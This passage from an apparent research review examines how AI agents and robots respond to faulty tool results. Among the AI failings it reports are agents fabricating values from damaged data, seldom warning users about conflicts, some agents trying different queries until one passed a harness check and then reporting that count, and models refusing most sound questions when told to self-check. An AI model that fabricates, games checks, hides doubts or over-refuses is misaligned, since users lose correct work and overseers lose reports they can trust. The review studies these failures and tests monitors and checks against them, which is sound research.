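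The 88% figure probably overstates how often agents in general ignore contradicting evidence, because the sample excluded successful runs, and agents that used the evidence to correct themselves may well have succeeded. Most of the mistakes also began with the agents' own decisions or things they made up, and few began with faulty tools. Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had not yet measured how well its labels agreed with those of human readers.

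### Telling someone

An agent that relies on a doubtful result can still protect its user by disclosing the doubt, but agents rarely did this in tests by Yang and colleagues. Among final answers that repeated a planted error from the search or code tool, only 4.2% included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of the warnings, including one in 53.3% of its search answers that repeated an error. The other 13 models together warned the user in 1.5% of such answers across both tools.

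Operators may not spot these errors either. When the agents in Kraishan's study received a plausible but wrong value, they left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials. Two fault-free runs matched each other only slightly more often, in 63.3% of cases. An operator who checked files and bookings would therefore see little difference, even if the agent had given the user a wrong number.

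Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined what agents report after a fault. They ran four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, with nine kinds of fault. Every task had a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. A language model classified each final answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, which means stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact, even if the agent calculated it correctly from incomplete data. For example, one agent read a file that the fault had cut in half, added up the remaining rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

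The agents fabricated in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them permission to read a file. After a denial, they usually reported that they could not get the data. The 38.3% is probably too low, because the fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs with partial data. In a further experiment that changed only what the tool returned at the same point in the task, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

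Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" to describe an agent accepting damaged data on first contact and basing its answer on it. In 91% of runs where data came back partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once. Too few agents retried more than once to show whether doing so would have helped.

The researchers then added a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. Once an error had appeared, the model reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool result and recalculated simple totals. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version relied on a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, and that model rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

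With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication was most common after partial data, where the improvement was smallest, with the rate falling only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened file produces no error message, so the monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs assigned this fault. Recalculating the total didn't catch the mistake either, because the total was correct for the rows the agent had received.

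### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered from faults about equally often.

Two other results suggest that reasoning helps. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted plausible search errors less often than the ordinary versions. The rate was 57.7% instead of 75.7% for the larger model, and 63.1% instead of 81.9% for the smaller. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

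The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kraishan looked for a written remark about the problem right after the faulty result, while the other two studies graded the final answer. A reasoning model might handle a bad result sensibly without remarking on it. Three pairs of models are also too few to settle the question.

### Is it usually right to trust a tool?

There is good evidence that trusting a tool is usually the right policy, which makes these failures look less damning. Six of the models tested by Yang and colleagues answered 94.2% of questions correctly when given correct search results, compared with about 53% from memory. When memory and search disagree, search is normally more likely to be right, especially about facts that change. The experiment was also harsh because it removed the right answer and made the relevant search results support the same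 wrong one, so the models could not discover the error by searching again.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, provide numbers for weighing this objection. They ran the same agents with correct tool results, misleading results or no useful results. An agent's average scores in these three conditions are *C*, *M* and *N*. If a share *p* of tasks have misleading results throughout and the rest have correct ones, an agent that always trusts the tool scores (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *M* on average, and one that ignores it scores *N*. The two scores are equal when *p* = (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *M*). The last column of the table gives this value of *p*, calculated from their figures.

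| Model and task | Correct results | No useful results | Misleading results | Break-even share of misleading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions using search | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, questions using search | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems using a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The search scores measure how closely the answer matches the correct one, and the calculator scores are percentages of correct answers. Both models are old, so the numbers are mainly illustrative. GPT-4o has a lower break-even point because it knows more without the tool and so has less to gain from it. Even so, an operator would probably replace a tool that misled the agent on a fifth of its tasks. One bad result did much less harm than repeated bad results. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score without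 useful results.

Always trusting a reasonably good tool is therefore better than always ignoring it. But the calculation leaves out the option of trusting some results and questioning others. It also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one, which is a poor assumption for an agent that issues refunds.

The general reliability of tools doesn't fully explain the arithmetic results either. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the prompt presented the same kind of number as information from the user. The comparison isn't perfect, since the agents with the tool also had an instruction to use it. Reliability is an even weaker reason for an agent to stay silent about a conflict. An agent could reasonably rely on a search result and still say that it conflicts with what the model expected.

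Rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter blocked every corrupted result, but the model's score rose by at most 5.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by up to 4.8 points. Qwen gained mainly on questions it could answer from memory. On other questions, discarding the evidence left the agent with no good answer, so it would have needed another source or a person to ask.

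### Which instructions helped?

Four of the studies tested whether adding a few sentences to the prompt made agents more careful, and a fifth tested a warning as part of its work on missing evidence.

| Instruction or warning | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check after every call whether the result is what you expected | Kraishan | Noticing of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Compare results with what you already know | Yang and colleagues | Adoption fell from 75.4% to 67.6% for search and from 40.2% to 31.2% for arithmetic |
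| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | Yang and colleagues | Adoption fell to 70.0% for search and 30.4% for arithmetic |
| Report conflicts and explain the basis for your answer | Yang and colleagues | Adoption fell to 72.0% for search and 38.6% for arithmetic |
| Report unavailable data and never invent a value | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% |
| Tool feedback may be unreliable | Zhang and colleagues | Scores rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points |
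| Missing evidence does not mean an action is safe | Lin and colleagues | No clear change in how often agents acted |

The instruction not to invent values worked best when the agent could already see that something was wrong. It cut fabrication from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but fabrication went from 38% to 40% after partial data. An agent that mistakes half a file for the whole file doesn't know that there is missing data to report.

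Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge lowered their accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%, mostly because one Qwen model dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify conflicts avoided this loss, and Yang and colleagues suggest it as a starting point, but its effect depended on the tool. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of arithmetic errors from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not reduce that model's adoption of search errors. A likely reason is that a corrupted search repeats the same wrong answer, whereas an agent can detect a code tool that distorts every number by asking it for 2 + 2. The instruction to report conflicts is harder to judge by adoption rates, because an agent can repeat a wrong answer and still disclose the conflict.

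One message did sharply reduce unsupported actions, even though it ought to have reassured the agents. Lin and colleagues had the requester say that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory, while the record stayed unavailable. The DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen agents then acted in 6, 10 and 6 of 43 runs, down from 23, 20 and 23. Perhaps the mismatch between the claim and the records made the gap more noticeable, but the experiment can't establish why the agents acted less often.

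Training has not yet done much better than prompting. Yang and colleagues tried four training methods on three open-weight models. Only one method led all three models to adopt search errors less often. It used pairs of responses to the same corrupted result and trained the models to prefer the one that did not adopt the error. The adoption rate fell by at most 4.7 points. The researchers used only 327 pairs, so training on more might achieve a larger reduction.

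## What can consistency checks settle, and when do they fail?

Agents often accept a wrong tool result, and sometimes repeat it even after detecting the error. A consistency check can run in ordinary code outside the model, so it works even when the model has not detected an error.

### Voting among sensors

Suppose a tank has three level sensors, each wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A controller uses the value that at least two of them agree on, so it can go wrong only when two or three sensors are wrong at once. Exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%, of the time, and all three are wrong 0.01³, or 0.0001%, of the time. The controller is therefore wrong about 0.03% of the time, or roughly once in 3,400 readings instead of once in 100. The figure would be lower if two faulty sensors tended to give different wrong values.

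With only two sensors, the controller would see a disagreement about 2% of the time but could not tell which sensor was wrong. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme explains in *737 AoA and Redundancy* (Satcom Guru, 2019) that two sources let a system recognize a failure and switch off the affected function, while a third lets it keep operating. Similarly, an agent whose two sources disagree has to look again, ask a person or stop, but with three it can often continue without help.

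### Testing a reading against a forecast

An agent with a single sensor can compare each reading with what it expected. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a laser to measure its distance from a wall. Its last position and the turning of its wheels lead it to forecast 10 m. Neither the forecast nor the laser is exact, and the gap between them normally has a spread (a standard deviation) of 0.5 m. The laser reads 12 m. The test divides the gap by the spread and squares the result:

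((12 − 10) / 0.5)² = 4² = 16

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a working sensor produces a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time. The robot rejects the reading because 16 is far above this cut-off. With these settings, it would accept any reading between about 8.7 and 11.3 m.

The cut-off sets the rate of false alarms. A working laser that takes ten readings a second would fail the test about once every ten seconds, and a robot that called a person each time would call too often to be useful. The test also works only if the designer sets a realistic spread. With a spread of 1 m, the same reading would score 4 and pass.

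A failed test shows that the reading and the forecast disagree, but the error may be in the forecast, for instance because a wheel slipped. A sensor that drifts slowly can also pass every test if the robot bases each forecast on the readings it has already accepted, because the forecasts then drift with the sensor.

### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a rule that every correct result satisfies. In a database, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. This rule can reveal that the database ignored the filter for Germany when it counted 4,812 canceled contracts. The table uses an assumed true count of 310 for Germany.

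| Query | If the country filter works | If the database ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled in October, in Germany | 310 | 4,812 |
| Canceled in October, not in Germany | 4,502 | 4,812 |
| Sum of the two | 4,812 | 9,624 |
| Canceled in October, all countries | 4,812 | 4,812 |

A sum of 9,624 can't be right when only 4,812 customers left. The check also covers the case where every customer who left was German, because the second query would then return zero and the sum would be 4,812.

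An invariant needs no forecast or cut-off, but it rests on assumptions. If some customers have no country on file, the database may leave them out of both counts, and the sum will fall short even though the German count is right. New cancellations between the queries can also break the invariant.

### How SilentGuard enforces a check

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a system called SilentGuard around rules like this one. They first tested 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query databases of genes, chemicals or scientific papers, by sending each one requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name.

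Eleven of the 15 APIs accepted at least one mistake without an error message. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test for page size returned fewer records than requested without a warning. These probes show that silent faults are easy to trigger, but not how often agents trigger them in daily use.

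SilentGuard runs in the harness. For a request that counts records, it works as follows:

1. If the API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses a name not on the list.
2. After a count with filters, the harness tests each condition in turn. If *C* is the condition and *A* stands for all the others, the count for *A* and *C* plus the count for *A* without *C* must equal the count for *A* alone. This takes two extra queries per condition.
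3. If the sum is wrong, the harness sends the original request once more and releases the new result if it passes.
4. If the result fails again, the harness removes the number before the model sees the response. The model may try another query or answer that it cannot determine the count.
5. If the model answers with a count that has not passed, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it gives "cannot be determined" as the answer itself.

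Some tools have no exact rule to check against, so SilentGuard also learns patterns from earlier correct responses, such as a price always being positive. Because a learned pattern can be wrong, the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of examples in which the pattern held. It withholds a result that breaks the pattern only if this estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples. Otherwise it shows the result with a warning. No learned pattern reached 98 examples in the tests, so the harness released results that passed, withheld those that failed an exact rule, and warned about those that failed a learned pattern.

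### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then tested what stops an agent from reporting a wrong count. Seven open-weight models each answered 36 questions about a catalog of 400 made-up records. The catalog had one of six silent faults, which repeated on every call, so asking the same question again did not help.

| Protection | Wrong answers under a silent fault |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
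| Prompt warns that tools can be wrong and allows "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
| Second model judges each result without a check, and the harness blocks what it suspects | 70.8% |
| Harness runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Harness warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Second model sees the results of the check, and the harness blocks what it suspects | 6.1% |
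| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% |

The table separates the effects of evidence that the result is wrong, permission to abstain, and enforcement. A second model that could block results barely helped until it could see the check's extra queries, because a plausible number alone contains no sign of an error. Permission to abstain helped just as little without evidence, but it made a large difference once the agent had a warning. Enforcement made the outcome depend much less on the model. With a warning and permission, wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models, while under SilentGuard no model exceeded 4%.

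The 70.1% figure for a plain warning slightly overstates the failure. In a version of the experiment with an earlier check, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, and the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43. A careful reader could have discounted those answers. The benchmark still counts them as wrong, which is fair for an agent whose number goes straight into another program.

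Hiding the failed count also mattered. In a variant where the harness accepted only checked counts but still showed the failed one, wrong answers rose to 8.8% on average and 24.8% for one model. About half of these wrong answers came from agents that kept sending different queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs without protection and 0.5% with SilentGuard. With a warning and permission to abstain, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 2.3% for Sol to 45.1% for Luna. When the researchers told the models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the models answered only 20.4% of the fault-free questions correctly, down from 92.1%, apparently because they refused most of them. With SilentGuard running the check in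 code, they answered 98.1% of those questions correctly.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard makes agents safer mainly by having them abstain. Under the six faults, agents answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost answers were correct. For example, one fault made the catalog ignore the word "not", which broke the check's queries but often didn't affect the reported count.

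Most tool calls in real use are sound, so Dip and colleagues also calculated results for a mixture of sound and faulty tasks. If a quarter of tasks have a silent fault, an agent with SilentGuard answers 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. An unprotected agent answers 90%, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. Out of 100 tasks, withholding answers therefore prevents about 20 wrong answers but also loses about 3 right ones. The agents in this benchmark could only send queries or answer, so the protected agent had nobody to ask about the 33 tasks it left unanswered.

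A check that identifies the mistake can help the agent recover. On nine real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. With SilentGuard, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. The parameter list accounts for all of this improvement, since it worked just as well alone. Many APIs' lists contained the correct filter name, so an agent could use it after its request was rejected. Agents recovered less often with APIs that expect filters inside a search phrase, where a list of parameter names does not show the right wording.

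Repairing results automatically is riskier. In another variant, the harness recalculated a failed count in a different way and passed on the new count as verified. This worked well for the faults it was built for, but on 216 tasks with six new kinds of fault, it released 102 wrong counts, 49 of them marked as verified.

Repeating every request worked better than SilentGuard when a fault cleared by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks built by other researchers, agents that repeated every request and used the second response completed 60.4% of tasks with a one-time fault, against 47.6% with SilentGuard. But repeating every request also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

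### When one fault misleads several sensors

The 0.03% error rate calculated for the three level sensors depends on their failing independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several sources wrong in the same way. Suppose dirt in the tank gives all three sensors the same wrong reading 0.1% of the time. The vote is then wrong about 0.1% + 0.03% = 0.13% of the time, more than four times as often as before. Adding sensors of the same kind barely helps. Five independent sensors would produce a wrong majority only 0.001% of the time, but if the dirt affects all five, the vote is still wrong just over 0.1% of the time.

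This kind of failure contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, on November 27, 2008, which killed all seven people on board. The crew were checking the leased aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, France's air accident investigators. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the main findings of the BEA's full report.

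The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the A320's computers use the sensors to stop pilots from reaching it. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. Within about two minutes, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 3.8.

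Both readings were normal for cruising flight, and they agreed. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning, and the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors, according to Flight Safety Foundation's summary. At about 3,000 feet, they slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection and waited for it to engage. It never did, because the stuck sensors still showed a safe angle. Sensor 3 was working, and the stall warning sounded at close to the right moment, but the crew lost control as they tried to recover. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

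The sensors were only part of the cause. The crew also had no special training for such flights, and Airbus's manual sets this test at 14,000 feet, which leaves far more room to recover. Still, Satcom Guru treats the accident as proof that two failed sensors can outvote a good one.

A different kind of check did detect the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. Ice in the sensors did not affect the fuel figures, so the two estimates diverged, and a cockpit screen displayed a message to check the weight. The crew missed it. Like the agents that received only a warning, they had evidence of a fault, but nothing forced them to act on it.

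Six years later, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board had a similar fault after leaving Bilbao, Spain. According to Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015), the computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. Two sensors froze at similar angles during the climb. Stall protection engages at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and that threshold soon fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The computers then rejected the third sensor, which was the only one working.

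The pilots stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the controls and messaged technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested switching off the third sensor's data unit if necessary, because an onboard fault message named that sensor, but this changed nothing. They then looked at the sensor readings and, 28 minutes after the pilots' first message, wrote back with the correct diagnosis that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit, and the controls returned to normal. Asking people worked here because the aircraft could keep flying while the crew waited, and because the technicians could see the individual readings as well as the result of the vote.

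Satcom Guru argues that the simplest remedy is to test each sensor without comparing it to the others. Such a test can detect a large constant error, for example, while the aircraft is still on the runway. After the two incidents, the US Department of Transportation required new software on the A320 family that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

### Are several models' answers independent votes?

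Software agents can hold votes too. An agent can put the same question to its model several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, or it can consult other models. Either way, the benefit depends on how often the voters make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth:

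effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two votes. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. At *ρ* = 0.3, eight answers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more answers cannot raise that number above 3.3.

Taking the majority answer from repeated samples favors the answer a model already prefers, whether or not it is right. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced accuracy in this way on most of the hard science problems tested with small models.

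Reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Matches were more common with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51%. Voting over eight samples still helped on these problems, capturing about a quarter of the possible improvement in either mode. But strong agreement among samples is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, though Ding's data did not record the exact version of the model.

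Consulting a different model is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A second model is therefore poor at catching mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

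Later studies estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth when it judges other models' work or labels data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten were worth 3.51. In the first panel, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 votes, although the panel still did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

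A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 2.1. This is a reason to sometimes ask a person instead of another model, provided the person knows something about the subject.

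All these measurements come from exams, forecasts and grading, and many of the models are old. They do not show how much models' errors overlap on an unclear photograph or a damaged file. The overlap could well be larger there, since everyone who reads the same faulty observation starts from the same mistake. Fifteen models that see only the number 4,812 have no more evidence about the filter than one model has, and a person who sees only that number is hardly better off.

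### What a passed check rules out

A passed check rules out only the faults that would have made it fail. Suppose a database filter for customers in Niger matches any country whose name begins with those letters, so it also counts customers in Nigeria. The opposite query leaves out both countries, so the two counts still add up to the total. Checking the sum can't detect this fault, however often the harness repeats the check. It also can't detect that the agent asked about September when the manager meant October.

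A pass should raise confidence more when the check catches most of the faults that actually occur. Suppose 10% of counts are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones without false alarms. Of every 1,000 counts, 900 right ones and 10 wrong ones pass, so 1.1% of the passing counts are wrong. If the check catches only 30% of the wrong counts, 7.2% of the passing counts are wrong.

Dip and colleagues showed that passing a check can be weak evidence that a count is right when the faults are unfamiliar. On the 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, which they ran through the harness without a model, 61% of the counts were wrong. SilentGuard withheld 122 counts and released 94. It withheld the wrong count whenever a result failed its check, but 53 of the 94 counts it released (56%) were still wrong. An agent that reports such a count should therefore name the test the count passed, for instance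 by stating that the German and non-German cancellations add up to the total. If the agent only calls the figure "verified", a manager may stop looking for faults that the test could not detect.

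## When is another look better than a question?

A consistency check can show that an observation is wrong, but it often can't supply the right one. For that, the agent needs new evidence. Active perception means moving a sensor or an object, or making a new query, to get evidence the first observation lacked. It works as a loop:

1. The agent observes the scene.
2. It lists the possibilities that still fit everything it has observed.
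3. If they all call for the same action, it commits to that action. If not, it looks again or asks a person, then returns to step 2.

The laboratory robot may be able to rule out either water or solvent by looking around the rack. If the label turns out to be torn, or if the robot only needs to know a person's preference, looking further won't help and the robot should ask.

A look can also involve touching things. *Zero-shot Interactive Perception* (2026) lets a robot move the camera on its wrist, push an object, pick it up and put it elsewhere, or lift it to a fixed camera. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot that weighs looking, handling objects, asking and acting against one another at every step. If it has to collect all the mugs in a room, it will miss some by acting too soon and waste time by exploring for too long. The proposal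 has no results so far.

### Looking, asking and guessing with a real robot arm

Liu and Yang tested the loop on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, made the decisions. They compared the loop with three methods that kept the camera still. One guessed from the first view, another asked the user to confirm one candidate at a time, and the third asked the user to choose among the candidates in view. Each of the four methods tried each of nine tabletop scenarios once, for a total of 36 trials.

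| What was missing | Look, and ask if needed | Guess | Confirm one candidate at a time | Choose among visible candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of a visible object (5 scenarios) | 5 right; 25 looks, no questions | 2 right | 5 right; 5 questions | 5 right; 5 questions |
| The user's preference (2 scenarios) | 2 right; 3 looks, 2 questions | None right | 2 right; 3 questions | 2 right; 2 questions |
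| The object itself, which was out of view (2 scenarios) | 2 right; 4 looks, 1 question | None right | None right; 1 question | None right; 1 question |

When the object was visible, asking was as accurate as looking. Looking saved one question per scenario, but the robot sometimes had to look many times. It took 16 looks to find the first volume among two books with the same title, which the other methods found by asking one question.

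When the user's preference was missing, the robot still had to ask, but looking first improved the question. After moving its camera, the robot could offer three medicines by name. From the fixed view, it asked whether the user meant the object "with a colorful pattern". In one trial, the user replied with the name of the medicine, but the robot could only confirm candidates, so it asked the same question again. The scoring of these scenarios was generous because the user's answer determined which box was correct. For example, one user asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems when the table held both probiotic and digestive tablets.

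Both fixed-view asking methods failed when the object was out of view. In one scenario, the user wanted digestive tablets that were outside the picture. A fixed-view robot offered a choice between the objects it could see, the user picked the white one on the left, and the robot chose the wrong box. The robot with the moving camera told the user that it could not see a box with that name and kept searching when the user repeated the request. In the other scenario, the fixed-view robots picked a wrong box without asking.

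A question that offers only visible candidates can't lead the agent to one that is out of view, however helpful the user is. An open question such as "I can't see it, where is it?" might have worked, but the fixed-view methods were not designed to ask one. The trials therefore show a weakness in questions that list only visible candidates, not in asking generally.

These results are not enough to estimate success rates. With only one trial per scenario, a second attempt might have gone differently. Combining the nine scenarios doesn't give a reliable rate either, because Liu and Yang chose them to illustrate particular kinds of missing information, not to represent the situations a household robot would encounter.

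### How can a robot tell which objects are doubtful?

The loop works only if the robot recognizes that more than one possibility remains. Asking the model how confident it is gives weak evidence, because the confidence comes from the same model as the mistake. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, estimate the doubt from outside the model, using its record on similar cases. Suppose someone asks for hairspray and the model points to a can that might be disinfectant. The method works as follows:

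1. The researchers collect examples, each with a picture, a request, an object, and a label stating whether the object matches the request. They record the model's answer to each.
2. For a new request, a program measures how far each example is from it in wording, in appearance, and in how the words relate to the picture. A distance *d* gives a weight of e^(−10*d*), and the program multiplies the three weights. An example at a distance of 0.05 on all three measures counts as 0.22 of a case, and one at 0.1 counts as only 0.05.
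3. The program estimates how often the model is right when it gives this answer. If the model answered "match" in examples with a total weight of 10, and those where it was right have a weight of 6, the probability is about 60%.
4. A final correction adjusts the probabilities so that about 60% of the answers rated at 60% are in fact right.

The robot may be uncertain because the similar examples conflict or because there are hardly any. With few examples, the estimate moves back toward the model's own answer, so the method measures the shortage of examples separately.

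The researchers tested the method on a one-armed mobile robot in ten scenes of seven objects, with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The robot could grasp objects, clear obstacles and ask questions. In 70 trials each, three versions of the method succeeded 86%, 84% and 97% of the time. GPT-5.1, an older model that made the decisions without these estimates, succeeded 59% of the time. Giving it the researchers' own perception software did not help (56%). In 54 of GPT-5.1's 60 failures across both setups, the robot matched the instruction to the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1's main error was committing too early.

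The versions with 11 and 2 failures differed only in which model worded the questions, so the wording may matter a lot. The person answering was always reliable, which makes any robot that asks look better than it would with a less reliable person. Asking more often doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, because in a separate test on recorded images with simulated answers, the method beat its rivals at every number of questions allowed. The 70 trials also came from only ten scenes, so they provide less information than 70 unrelated tasks would.

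### Did the robot misperceive, or did the world change?

Suppose a robot has recorded that a cup is on the table, but its camera shows no cup. Something may be blocking the view, in which case the robot should look again. If someone has moved the cup, or the robot has dropped it, the robot needs a new plan.

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for separating these cases. Before each action, the robot checks the conditions the action requires, such as a cup being on the table. Afterward, it checks the intended result, such as the cup being in its gripper. For each check, it gives a vision-language model five differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same picture. If the answers conflict, or the model rates the view as inadequate, the robot moves in a direction the model suggests and repeats the check.

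If a clear view still contradicts the records, the robot corrects them and makes a new plan. A check that fails right after an action suggests that the action went wrong, while one that fails before an action suggests that something has moved or that the records were already wrong.

In 100 trials of household tasks, such as cutting a lemon, the system succeeded 88% of the time. At least one unexpected event occurred in 72 of the trials. OK-Robot, a system that does not choose new views, succeeded 76% of the time, and another called COWP succeeded 69% of the time. These systems differ in other ways, so looking again may not explain the whole gap.

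In a simulation with injected failures, the robot completed 66.5% of tasks with both kinds of check, 53.0% with only the checks after actions, and 41.5% with only the checks before them. The checks after actions helped more because grasping and cutting failed most often, and those failures are visible only after the action.

Five answers from one model are not independent, and the same model then judges whether the view was good enough. When the system reaches its limit on the number of looks, it accepts the majority answer and carries on, even if the answers still conflict. Oloo and colleagues did not include a step for asking a person at that point, when a question could be most useful.

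### Look, then check, then ask

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a sequence that does include asking a person. When the robot is unsure about an object, it picks the object up, holds it in front of the camera and consults a vision-language model. If the result is still uncertain or shows a mismatch, the robot asks someone. The researchers only demonstrated this sequence, so the success rates above do not apply to it.

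Looking before asking makes sense when looking is easy and safe. Even if the look doesn't settle the matter, it can make the question easier to answer, as it did with the medicines. The laboratory robot might read the whole label, compare it with the inventory, and then ask the chemist, "This bottle is labeled water, but the inventory lists a solvent in this position. Which is right?" If the robot asked only "What is in this bottle?", the chemist might read out the label and miss the conflict.

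The robot should sometimes ask before taking another look. If the person is nearby and the look would take minutes, asking first is quicker. If the look itself could be dangerous, the robot should ask before it touches anything.

### Looking takes time and can do harm

In Zhang and colleagues' system, one round of visual processing takes about 5 to 10 seconds. At that speed, the 16 looks at the two books would take 80 to 160 seconds, not counting the arm's movements.

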